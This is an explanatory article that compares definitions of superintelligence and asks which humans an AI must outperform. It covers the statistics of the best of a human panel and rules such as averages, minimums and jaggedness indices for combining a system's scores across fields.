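# Superintelligence measured against the best human experts, and what human obsolescence would mean

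## What is superintelligence, and how do its definitions differ?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of ability at which a system far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Nearly everyone who uses the word means an artificial system, hence the abbreviation ASI (artificial superintelligence). AI companies that intend to build superintelligence and campaigners who want to ban it do not always mean the same thing by the term. Fortune (2025) noted that it had no agreed formal definition, and Outlook India reported in 2026 that there was still no agreed technical threshold for reaching it.

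Discussions of superintelligence often use four related terms. A narrow system performs well in one field or a few, as a chess program does. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks; some writers set that level at the median adult and others at the expert. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems with each other or with people. An AI agent is a system that can act as well as answer questions. Given a goal, it plans the steps, uses tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and works with little supervision. Being an agent is separate from being highly capable, since many agents are weak and a superintelligence could in principle only answer questions.

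### The main definitions since 1965

In 1951, before there was a settled word for superintelligence, Alan Turing reasoned that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do (quoted in Wilks, 2019). Even if people kept it subservient, for instance by switching it off at strategic moments, he thought they should, as a species, "feel greatly humbled".

Turing did not say how much more intelligent such a machine would be. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a more definite standard in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at that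 too. It could then design a better machine, which could do the same again, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". Good claimed that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine.

The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from a December 1997 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (Bostrom, 1997). Bostrom specifically lists social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among the things it must be better at. Without that list, a machine that calculates superbly but has no social skills might seem close to superintelligent. The revised text, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), adds a paragraph that excludes companies and the scientific community. These can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom's view is that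 they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than one human brain, since nobody can, for example, have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Bostrom kept revising his definition. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay for the website Edge, kept the best human brains as the comparison but required superiority only in "every significant cognitive domain". The 2014 book of the same title no longer mentions the best brains. By its definition, an intellect is superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of online notes on the book, quotes this definition and acknowledges that it is vague, because "humans" could mean typical people or the best ones, and it is unclear whose interest decides which domains count.

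By July 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, had set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. That month Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company defined superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way" (*Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025). Taken literally, this demands about as much breadth as a definition can, because a machine that lacked even one human skill would not qualify. Zuckerberg probably did not mean it so literally. He also published a long memo about superintelligence that month but, as Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'* pointed out, never defined the term there.

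In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, launched a petition to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. The introduction to the petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, describes the companies' goal as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement itself, which more than 70,000 people have signed, doesn't define the term. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a looser definition, AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, which could leave out nearly half of those tasks. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, gave a third description in an interview for CBS News' *Humans are "close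 to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. He said that a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together "would certainly count", but this example doesn't set a minimum.

Two definitions from 2026 change whom the system is compared with. In April, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a policy paper on preparing the economy for superintelligence. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported that the paper defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest humans. The Decoder's account, unlike Goldman's, includes the condition that the system must do so even when those humans have AI to help them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, instead compares the system with large, well-coordinated groups of experts.

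### The four choices in every definition

Anyone who defines superintelligence has to decide which people the system must outperform, in which fields, by how much, and at what cost or speed. Leaving out one of these requirements is also a decision, because it widens the definition. Without a minimum speed, for example, slow systems can qualify.

| Definition | Which people | Which fields | By how much | Cost or speed |
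|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 1997 | The best human brains | Practically every field, social skills included | "Much smarter" | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 2014, as in the *Superintelligence Reading Group* | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" | Not stated |
| Zuckerberg for Meta, 2025 | "Human intelligence" | Every way | Any margin | Not stated |
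| Future of Life Institute petition, 2025 | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 2026, as in The Decoder | The smartest humans with AI help | Not stated | Any margin | Not stated |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Large groups of experts | Virtually all tasks and domains | Reliably better | A tenth of the time or less |

These definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose a system outperforms every living chemist, programmer and tax lawyer but is poor at calming a frightened patient or chairing a meeting. It could well meet the press release's standard of most cognitive tasks, but it fails Zuckerberg's. It would probably fail Bostrom's 1997 definition too, because although the word "practically" allows some exceptions, Bostrom lists social skills by name.

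The margin is the vaguest of the four. "Far", "much", "greatly" and "significantly" all mean that a narrow win is not enough, but none comes with a number. Ratings can measure the gap between a chess program and the world champion, but nobody has a comparable unit for general wisdom.

Most of the definitions in the table don't specify cost or speed, though both matter a great deal in practice. By those definitions, a machine that needed a year and a billion dollars to produce a slightly better legal brief than the best lawyer could write in a week would still have outperformed the lawyer. Genewein and colleagues require the system to do the same work perhaps ten times faster, or more, but they don't specify a cost. Cost is part of the definition of a related term, "high-level machine intelligence", which a 2022 survey of AI researchers used for the point at which unaided machines can do every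 task better and more cheaply than human workers.

A superintelligence's advantage can also be speed alone. The reading group notes in *Superintelligence 5* summarise three forms of superintelligence from Bostrom's 2014 book. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is strongest on jobs that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all. A speed superintelligence would tie with the human whose abilities it matches on an exam with no time limit, but would easily win on a timed one. Whether it outperforms that human therefore depends on the time allowed, which most of the definitions don't mention.

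### Narrow and general ability

A good chess program plays better than any person who has ever lived, but it can do nothing else. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, are also limited to one domain. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude both systems from their definition for this reason. Every definition in the table that specifies its fields also excludes such systems, with a phrase such as "practically every field" or "essentially all cognitive tasks". A chess program would not meet these definitions by getting better at chess, because it would still lack ability in other fields.

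Recent general models are harder to classify. They write, program, translate and solve mathematical problems, so they are not narrow, and they beat nearly everyone in some of these fields. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes systems that can outperform the smartest humans at some of the most challenging intellectual competitions, but calls them "spiky", with serious weaknesses. This unevenness is usually called jaggedness. A jagged system can be far above the best human in one field and below an ordinary adult in another, so whether it counts as superintelligent depends on how many fields the definition covers and how strict its standard is in each.

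Some writers apply the word "superintelligence" to single fields. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a statement of the company's philosophy, refers to a "cybersecurity superintelligence" and a hypothetical superintelligent lawyer. If "cybersecurity superintelligence" means only an AI that is better than any human at security work, it describes a narrow system, and chess programs have been superintelligent in the same sense for decades.

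### What the definitions leave open

All of these definitions concern what a system can do. Bostrom writes in his revised paper that a superintelligence might or might not be conscious, and the other definitions do not mention consciousness, so researchers can compare a machine's proofs or diagnoses with an expert's even while philosophers disagree about whether the machine is conscious. Evidence of superhuman performance is therefore not, by itself, evidence of consciousness.

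Bostrom also leaves the material open, so a superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. It is harder to decide what counts as a single system. In his paper, Bostrom excludes companies because he doesn't consider a company an intellect, but his 2014 book has a category for collectives of smaller intellects. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, much as many copies of today's language models run at once. On that view, a thousand AI agents that share what they learn could qualify together even if none of them would individually.

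### Outperforming people and doing without them

People often conflate the claim that AI outperforms people with the claim that nobody needs people any more, at least for some purpose. The definitions above support only the first claim, but the inference from it to the second dates back to Good's paper. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and concluded that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Bostrom made the same inference more directly in a 2009 essay, arguing that superintelligence would be the last invention people ever needed to make because, by definition, it would be much better at inventing.

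Better inventors make other inventors unnecessary only if something else is also true, for example that there are enough of the better ones to do all the inventing, or that the others could add nothing to their work. Both may be true of machines that can copy themselves, but these are claims about supply and collaboration, which a comparison of abilities cannot establish.

Others separate superintelligence from human obsolescence. The Future of Life Institute's petition lists "human economic obsolescence" among the concerns that superintelligence has raised, alongside loss of control and extinction, so obsolescence is a feared result there, not part of the definition. In its statement of philosophy, Meta predicts AI beyond human capacity within a few years, but more employment over time. The forecast is coherent, although Meta has an obvious interest in it.

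Genewein and colleagues considered building the second claim into the definition. Under this "human obsolescence" version, a system is superintelligent when it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They judged that this would be stricter than their own definition, possibly much stricter, and decided against it. They also warned against reading too much into human obsolescence, since people who could add no cognitive work would still have to direct the system toward results that people find worthwhile. How much work that would leave is uncertain, because a system better than everyone at social understanding might need very little direction.

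OpenAI's condition about AI help comes close to the same idea, but how close depends on which AI provides the help. If it is an older or weaker system, the condition only makes the standard harder to meet. If it is the superintelligence itself, people could always tie with it by submitting its answers unchanged, so it could outperform them only where their involvement made the work worse.

The second claim can also be true without the first. A program that is somewhat less accurate than a good bookkeeper but costs a hundredth as much could leave a firm with no reason to employ bookkeepers, even though it would meet none of the definitions in the table.

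## Which people does an AI have to beat?

A claim that an AI is better than people needs to specify which people. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre objects to the phrase "human-level" because people differ so much at any given kind of mental work that there is no single human level to reach. The comparison groups in use range from the ordinary adult to the whole species, and the same system can look superhuman compared with an ordinary adult but weak compared with the species.

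### From the median adult to all of humanity

The lowest bar in common use is the ordinary adult. Genewein and colleagues set AGI at roughly the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a slightly higher bar, the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult". A Google DeepMind proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), would compare systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. The comparison is meant to show how systems will cope with real situations, which require knowledge that people mostly acquire through schooling and have in full only as adults.

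None of these groups is a useful standard for superintelligence. The median adult can't read a brain scan or write a compiler, so a system could beat that adult at both and still be no use to a hospital or a software company.

A trained professional is much harder to beat than the median person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked forecasters about a system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The institute also calls this AGI, despite the far higher bar.

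The standards above professionals are, in rising order, the best individual in each field, a large organisation of experts, and all of humanity. The last is ambiguous. The Future of Life Institute's petition describes systems that outperform "all humans", which could mean each person individually, in which case the standard is again the best individual. It could also mean everyone working together, like the eight billion people in Max Tegmark's example, which is the highest standard.

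*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), another Google DeepMind paper, is the best-known attempt to define the lower part of this range numerically. It sorts AI systems into five levels of performance and, separately, into narrow and general ones.

| Level | Threshold | Skilled adults out of 1,000 who could still be better | Narrow systems at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Not stated | Simple rule-based programs |
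| 2, Competent | 50th percentile | 500 | Siri and other voice assistants |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | 100 | Grammarly, a grammar checker |
| 4, Exceptional | 99th percentile | 10 | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100 per cent of people | None | AlphaFold, Stockfish (chess) |

In this scheme, a general system that reaches Level 5 is an artificial superintelligence. A general system reaches a level by meeting its threshold on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues decline to specify what share counts as "most".

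From Level 2 upward, the percentiles count only adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the levels harder to reach than they look, because the 50th percentile of people who can program is far above the 50th percentile of all people. The rule is also easy to forget, as when the same paper puts DALL-E 2, an image generator, at the Expert level because its pictures are better than most people could draw. The system would presumably have ranked lower against working illustrators.

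Outperforming everyone probably has to mean winning more dependably than Deep Blue did, which would explain its placing. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion, in 1997, but only by a single point, and it lost one game. Stockfish fits the description better because no human player can hope to beat it.

### Nobody is the best at everything

No one person is the best human in every field. The best chess player, the best oncologist and the best tax lawyer are three people, and each may be bad at the other two jobs. Aguirre defines full AGI as the ability to do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and adds, "No human has this type of intelligence." It is what a large collection of top experts would have if someone could combine them. He asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know of combined into one person, who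 also speaks 100 languages and works for less than the minimum wage.

He also gives a real example, MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 academic subjects. The leading models of early 2025 scored about 90 per cent on it. Experts score roughly that in their own subject, but no individual could plausibly do so in all 57.

It matters whether a system has to beat each person overall or at what that person does best. Suppose 57 specialists, each in a different subject, score 95 in their own subject and 50 in the rest, while a system scores 90 in everything. Each specialist averages about 51, so the system beats all of them overall by nearly 40 points, but in every subject it loses to that subject's specialist. People could truthfully describe this system either as smarter than any human or as not yet better than the experts at anything.

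Writers who mean the composite disagree about what to call a system that reaches it. Morris and colleagues use "superintelligence" for a system that outdoes everyone across a wide range of tasks. Aguirre calls a system at or above top-expert level AGI, and reserves "superintelligence" for one that outperforms collective human expertise. In its forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project uses "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" for a system at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" for something well beyond that.

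### Ten years, tens of thousands of experts

Genewein and colleagues give the most concrete version of the collective standard. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem, with the technology and cultural artefacts, such as textbooks, available in 2010. They compare the size of this group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. A superintelligence has to outperform such groups reliably, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A group of 30,000 would put in 300,000 working years, and the system would have about a year to do better.

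They use "collective" to mean the best that people recruited from the whole world could achieve, whether alone or in a group of the ideal size. Individuals are included because committees are bad at some tasks, such as writing sonnets, and a system shouldn't get credit for writing a better sonnet than 30,000 people drafting one together. Under this definition, the collective can give the job to its best poet, so the collective bar is never lower than the individual one.

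This standard is also higher than what any real organisation achieves, so a system could outperform all of them and still fall short. The standard assumes that the imaginary group is well coordinated, while actual companies and research fields duplicate work, quarrel over credit and lose track of what they know.

The date is there because better schooling, instruments and AI keep raising human performance. Without a fixed year, the bar would rise with every new tool, including any superintelligence people could use. Genewein and colleagues note that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one. The Forecasting Research Institute chose 2025 instead, when professionals could already use chatbots to draft letters or debug programs. Its baseline may include some AI help, which the 2010 baseline excludes.

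A fixed bar becomes outdated. A system that beat the experts of 2010 might still lose to the experts of 2040 with the tools of 2040, and whether people can still contribute in 2040 depends on the later comparison. Genewein and colleagues considered and rejected a "human obsolescence" definition, which would have used a bar that moves as experts and their tools change.

### The best of 24 and the best of a million

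Researchers can't test a system against everyone, so they recruit a small panel and check whether the system beats the best person on it. How much a win proves depends on how close that person is to the best in the whole population.

Suppose that skill at some task follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, in which about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. If someone draws *n* people at random, how far above the average should the best of them be? There is no simple exact formula, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation for any *n* from 2 to 100 million. In standard deviations, the answer is

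(0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a panel of 24, ln 24 is about 3.18 and the logarithm of that is about 1.16. The bracket then comes to 1.18, and its fourth power is 1.95. The best of 24 people should therefore be about 1.95 standard deviations above the average. For 10,000 people the figure is about 3.85, and for a million it is about 4.86 (the formula overshoots both by less than 0.01).

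Many people fall between 1.95 and 4.86 standard deviations above the average. In a population of a million, roughly 26,000 people are above 1.95, and all of them would still be ahead of a system that only just beats the best member of a typical panel of 24.

Luck further weakens the panel's verdict. The best score varies from one panel of 24 to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so one panel might set the bar near 1.5 and another near 2.5. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest score in their human sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They instead describe a system at the 99th percentile, and warn that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability.

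The same arithmetic shows that Morris and colleagues space their levels unevenly. On a bell curve, Competent (the 50th percentile) is at zero, Expert (the 90th) at 1.28 standard deviations and Exceptional (the 99th) at 2.33. If a million people have the skill, the best of them is at about 4.86, so the step from Exceptional to Superhuman is longer than the distance from Competent to Exceptional. Its length also depends on how many people practise the skill. With only 10,000 practitioners, the best is about one standard deviation lower, so a system needs less ability, relative to the average practitioner, to be "superhuman" at an obscure skill than at a popular one.

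The AI Futures Project tried to remove this dependence. It defines a superintelligence as an AI that leads the best human by twice as much as the best human leads the median professional. The AI must therefore be three times as far above the median as the best human is. If ability follows a bell curve, that is about 11.6 standard deviations in a profession of 10,000 people and 14.6 in a profession of a million, so the requirement would rise by three standard deviations just because more people did the work. To prevent this, the project uses the same hypothetical population for every task, which is everyone who has taken the SAT, the American college admissions test, if they had all been professionally trained in that task.

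All of these figures assume that panel members are drawn at random. Recruiters don't choose them that way, and how they choose can easily matter more than the size of the panel. Twenty-four grandmasters make a far stronger chess panel than 24 club players. But the best people in a profession are often too busy or too expensive to sit a test for researchers.

The bell curve is also an assumption, and a mild one, because under it the level expected of the best person rises very slowly as the population grows. Going from a million people to a hundred million adds only about 0.8 standard deviations. That level can rise much faster if the distribution has a longer tail, meaning more people far from the average. In calculations published by San José State University, the expected maximum grows roughly with the logarithm of the sample size under a normal distribution, but almost in proportion to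 the sample size under a very heavy-tailed one.

Human skill is unlikely to be as extreme as that second case, but a milder case is enough to change the conclusion. Suppose the logarithm of researchers' output follows a bell curve, and each standard deviation multiplies output by about 2.7. The best of 24 researchers, at 1.95 standard deviations above the median, would then produce about 7 times the median output, and the best in a million, at 4.86, about 129 times. A system that just beat the best of 24 would have about a twentieth of the output of the best in a million. A longer tail makes a win over a small panel weaker evidence that a system can beat the world's best, and the tail may be long in fields where a few people do most of the important work.

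### Tools, cost and speed

How hard an expert is to beat depends on the tools the expert can use, such as a library, a computer or an AI assistant. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people compared with an AI may use tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer could depend on the task. In their example, it makes little sense to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids, because the car would replace drivers who have them.

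Burnell and colleagues would at least give people the same tools as the AI system. They also warn that if both sides can search the internet, a test meant to measure memory for historical events will measure searching instead. This matters more for tests of a particular mental faculty than for tests of superintelligence, where the question is usually who gets the better result. Surgeons and engineers work with instruments, and a contest that took those away would hold the AI to a lower standard than their everyday work.

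AI tools complicate the comparison, because experts who use them are relying partly on a machine. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which ranks AI systems by level, goes further and allows the comparison group to be the best existing automated system instead of a team of experts. In that case, a new system could outperform everyone in the field and still fail to qualify because an older program was as good. The scale still gives both sides the same tasks, infrastructure and price caps.

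The scale's required margin over teams of experts is weaker than it sounds. The system must have a statistically significant lead in each family of tasks, for example an average lead of two standard errors. A standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If the difference between the two sides typically varies by 10 points from task to task, the system needs a lead of 2 points on 100 tasks but only 0.2 points on 10,000. With enough tasks, almost any consistent lead would pass, even one too small to fit what people mean by superintelligence.

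Whether cost should count depends on what the comparison is for. The Forecasting Research Institute allows an AI to cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. That limit is generous for a claim about jobs, since few firms would pay five times the wage for slightly better bookkeeping. It may be too strict for a claim about ability, since a system that found a cure for Alzheimer's disease after every laboratory had failed would be extraordinary even if it cost fifty times the researchers' salaries.

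Researchers also have to choose how to treat speed. Burnell and colleagues want it measured across all kinds of tasks but reported separately from ability, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still consider it important because a system that fixes a bug in a minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, apply a time limit, so a system that took ten years over each problem would not qualify, even if it solved problems beyond any research field.

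### One person or an organisation?

The individual standard is practical to apply. Chess has ratings, mathematics has competitions, and in many professions colleagues broadly agree on who is outstanding. A standard based on 30,000 experts can't be tested directly, because nobody can assemble them, confine them to 2010 technology and wait ten years. The nearest substitute would be to test whether a system could reproduce a decade of a field's progress in a year, but current systems' training data already describes that progress.

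Comparing AI with individual experts also identifies important changes earlier. A system that outperformed each expert at their own job and could run in many copies would transform most offices, whether or not it could outdo a whole research field. Genewein and colleagues partly concede this, writing that even a system that only reached expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI.

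The case for the collective standard starts from the fact that much of what people do takes a group. No individual designs a modern processor or runs a large vaccine trial from start to finish. Even the best individual would score close to zero on these tasks, so beating that person would be no achievement, and the AI should be compared with a firm or a laboratory network instead.

An AI system isn't a single individual either. If a company can run a million copies of a system that equals one expert, comparing one copy with one person is a poor measure of what the company can do. But comparing a million copies with one person unfairly favors the AI. Genewein and colleagues chose a high bar partly to avoid deciding where an individual ends and a collective begins. Their bar is better for claims about what AI could do that human institutions cannot. For claims about a given profession, comparison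 with individuals is enough, provided they are among the best.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against using human baselines as the anchor. Systems that improve by playing against themselves or by searching through many possibilities can surpass people without imitating them, so a "human-level" target may only steer researchers toward the tasks that people happen to do. The paper proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to a new task instead. Yet it defines its own goal as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, which leaves open which humans the system must exceed.

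## How can ability in different fields be combined into one judgement?

The definitions of superintelligence require one verdict on a system that has many abilities. An aggregation rule produces that verdict from the system's scores in different fields, for example by taking their average or using only the lowest. Two researchers who agree on every score can still disagree about whether the system is superintelligent if they use different rules.

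### Units, fields and weights

Different fields measure ability in different units. Chess uses ratings, exams use percentages, and a translation agency might count its translators' errors per page. Researchers have to convert these scores to a common unit before combining them, and the choice of unit can change which system ranks highest.

Suppose people average 50 points on each of two tests, with a standard deviation of 20 points on the first test and 5 on the second. System A scores 70 and 50, and System B scores 50 and 60. In points, A has the higher average, 60 to 55. In standard deviations above the human average, A scores 1 and 0 while B scores 0 and 2, so B has the higher average, 1 to 0.5. The conversion favors B because scoring ten points above average is a bigger achievement on a test where people's scores vary little.

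Burnell and colleagues score a system by percentile, the share of a human sample that it outperforms. Percentiles are easy to read, but they stop at 100. A system that barely beats the best person in the sample gets the same score as one far beyond everybody, which is a serious drawback when the definition includes the word "far".

Researchers also have to choose which fields to include, and *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do so. They can use cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, which gives about ten to twenty categories. They can use practical skills, of which one American government database has 232 and a European Commission database about 14,000. Or they can use the tasks people use AI for, though these change as the economy does.

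A list of fields sets their weights in an average, even when nobody intends it to. If every entry counts equally, splitting mathematics into algebra, geometry and probability triples its influence. Explicit weights are no easier to defend. For instance, weighting fields by wages would give investment banking a large weight and raising one's own children none.

### The average and the lowest score

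Averaging scores across fields lets strength in one field make up for weakness in another. A definition that requires superiority in "every" field is instead a lowest-score rule, because a system that falls short in any one field fails the whole test.

The better rule depends on whether one ability can stand in for another. A lawyer with a poor memory can keep good notes, but no other skill makes up for a pilot's inability to land. *A Definition of AGI* uses the term "capability contortions" for substitutions in AI systems that resemble the lawyer's notes. Developers make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it a very large context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. This is expensive, and it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. An average might therefore be a fair measure of such a system on tasks that take an afternoon but a poor one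 on tasks that take a month.

The lowest-score rule has the advantage of needing no weights. A system that meets the standard in every field also meets it on a weighted average, whatever the weights are. If it misses the standard in even one field, someone who cares almost entirely about that field can reasonably say that it falls short overall. So a system's lowest score must pass before people who disagree about the weights will all accept that the system has passed.

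But the "every field" rule becomes stricter as researchers divide the fields more finely, because adding a field can lower the lowest score but never raise it. Measurement error makes this worse. Suppose a system is truly one standard deviation above the human average in each of 100 fields, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest downward error should be about 2.5 times 0.5, or 1.25, so the lowest measured score would be around −0.25, and the system would wrongly appear to be below average in at least one field.

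This is a good reason for definitions to use "practically every" or "essentially all". A quota, such as 95 fields out of 100, allows a few unlucky results, but it also allows real failures, and it counts failing at five obscure board games the same as failing at five things every manager has to do.

The geometric mean is another compromise. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* uses it to combine ten scores between 0 and 1, for qualities such as planning, memory and coordination. The formula is

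C = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W)

where each x is a score, each w is its weight, and W is the sum of the weights. Because the formula multiplies scores, one low score drags down the total. With equal weights, nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.82 but a geometric mean of 0.72. If the weak score is zero, the geometric mean is zero too.

This method penalises lopsided systems, but the total changes sharply when a score is close to zero. A score of 0.01 still leaves a total of 0.57, so a few test questions could decide whether the system gets a respectable mark or zero. The total also depends on the scale's weights, which by default are 1.5 for the ability to revise oneself, 0.5 for physical action and 1 for everything else. For software agents the weight on physical action falls to zero, so a chatbot loses nothing for being unable to pick up a cup.

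### A worked example of jaggedness

An average says little about how uneven a system is, so Morris and colleagues propose measuring jaggedness separately. They first compare the system with a human baseline on each task:

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the system's score, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation. They then clip the result, replacing anything above a limit C with C and anything below −C with −C. In their example C is 3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

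J = √[(1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²]

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average clipped score. J is zero when the system is equally far above or below people on every task, and it can't exceed C.

Morris and colleagues apply the method to two Google models from 2025, using two tests. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics competition with 15 problems, and people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles, and people averaged 64.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 22.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 in mathematics, which is (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99, standard deviations above the human average. It scored 41 per cent on the puzzles, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the human average.

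| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's average across the two tests is above the human average, but about 84 per cent of people do better at the visual reasoning puzzles. It therefore passes a rule that averages the fields but fails one that requires it to pass in every field. Its average also depends on the weights, and falls below the human average if visual reasoning gets more than about 66 per cent of the weight. Gemini 3 Pro is above the human average on both tests, so it stays above under any weights. It is still far from beating the best people, since 0.47 standard deviations above the human average is only about the 68th percentile.

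Morris and colleagues treat the human average in mathematics as coming from a sample of experts, while the average for the puzzles represents people in general. Most adults would solve very few AIME problems, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would presumably reach the limit of 3 if it were measured against ordinary adults. The model's average would then double to 0.99 and its J would rise to 2.01, without any change in the model.

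The tests also limit how far above the baseline a system can score. A perfect score is only 2.50 standard deviations above the baseline on AIME 2025 and 1.57 on the puzzles. A system that got everything right would average 2.04 with a J of 0.47, so it would look slightly jagged despite showing no weakness on either test.

Clipping addresses two problems. The formula breaks down if no human can do a task at all, because the human standard deviation is then zero, and a single enormous score could outweigh all the others. Morris and colleagues concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of people, which would put it at about 2.3 or 3.1.

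All of these limits are too low for judging superintelligence. On a bell curve, the best of a million people is about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, but a limit of 3 gives the same score to that person, to someone who is one in 740, and to a machine far better than both. Clipped scores can show that a system has no weak fields, but not that it far outperforms the best people in any field.

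The average and J together limit how bad the worst field can be. In a set of N scores, none can be further below the average than J times the square root of N − 1. With ten scores that multiplier is 3, so if the average is 2 and J is 0.5, every score is at least 0.5. With 100 scores the multiplier is almost 10, and the same average and J guarantee practically nothing about the worst score, so anyone checking a long list of fields has to look at the individual scores.

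### Profiles from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* takes its fields from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed the theory by studying which test results tend to go together, drawing on more than a century of data. The framework has ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. These were the results for two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
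|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two years, and on its own it would suggest that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI. The lowest score stayed at zero because neither model could store new long-term memories. A geometric mean would also be zero for both models, so either of these measures alone would show no progress.

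*A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that other weights would be reasonable, and they would change the total considerably. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 points each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40, GPT-5 would score 74. If those three counted for 5 points each, it would score about 48. The paper also warns that a system with a total of 90 could have no long-term memory, and recommends publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

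A simpler limitation of the framework as a measure of superintelligence is that it stops at the level of a well-educated adult. A system that just reached that level and one that was a thousand times better would both score 100. This limit is intentional, and the paper defines superintelligence separately, in the words of Bostrom's 2014 book.

Burnell and colleagues also divide cognition into ten parts, but theirs include attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), and mathematics has no separate entry. In *A Definition of AGI*, speed is worth a tenth of the total, so a slow system could lose up to ten points. Burnell and colleagues report speed separately, so the same system would lose none under their framework.

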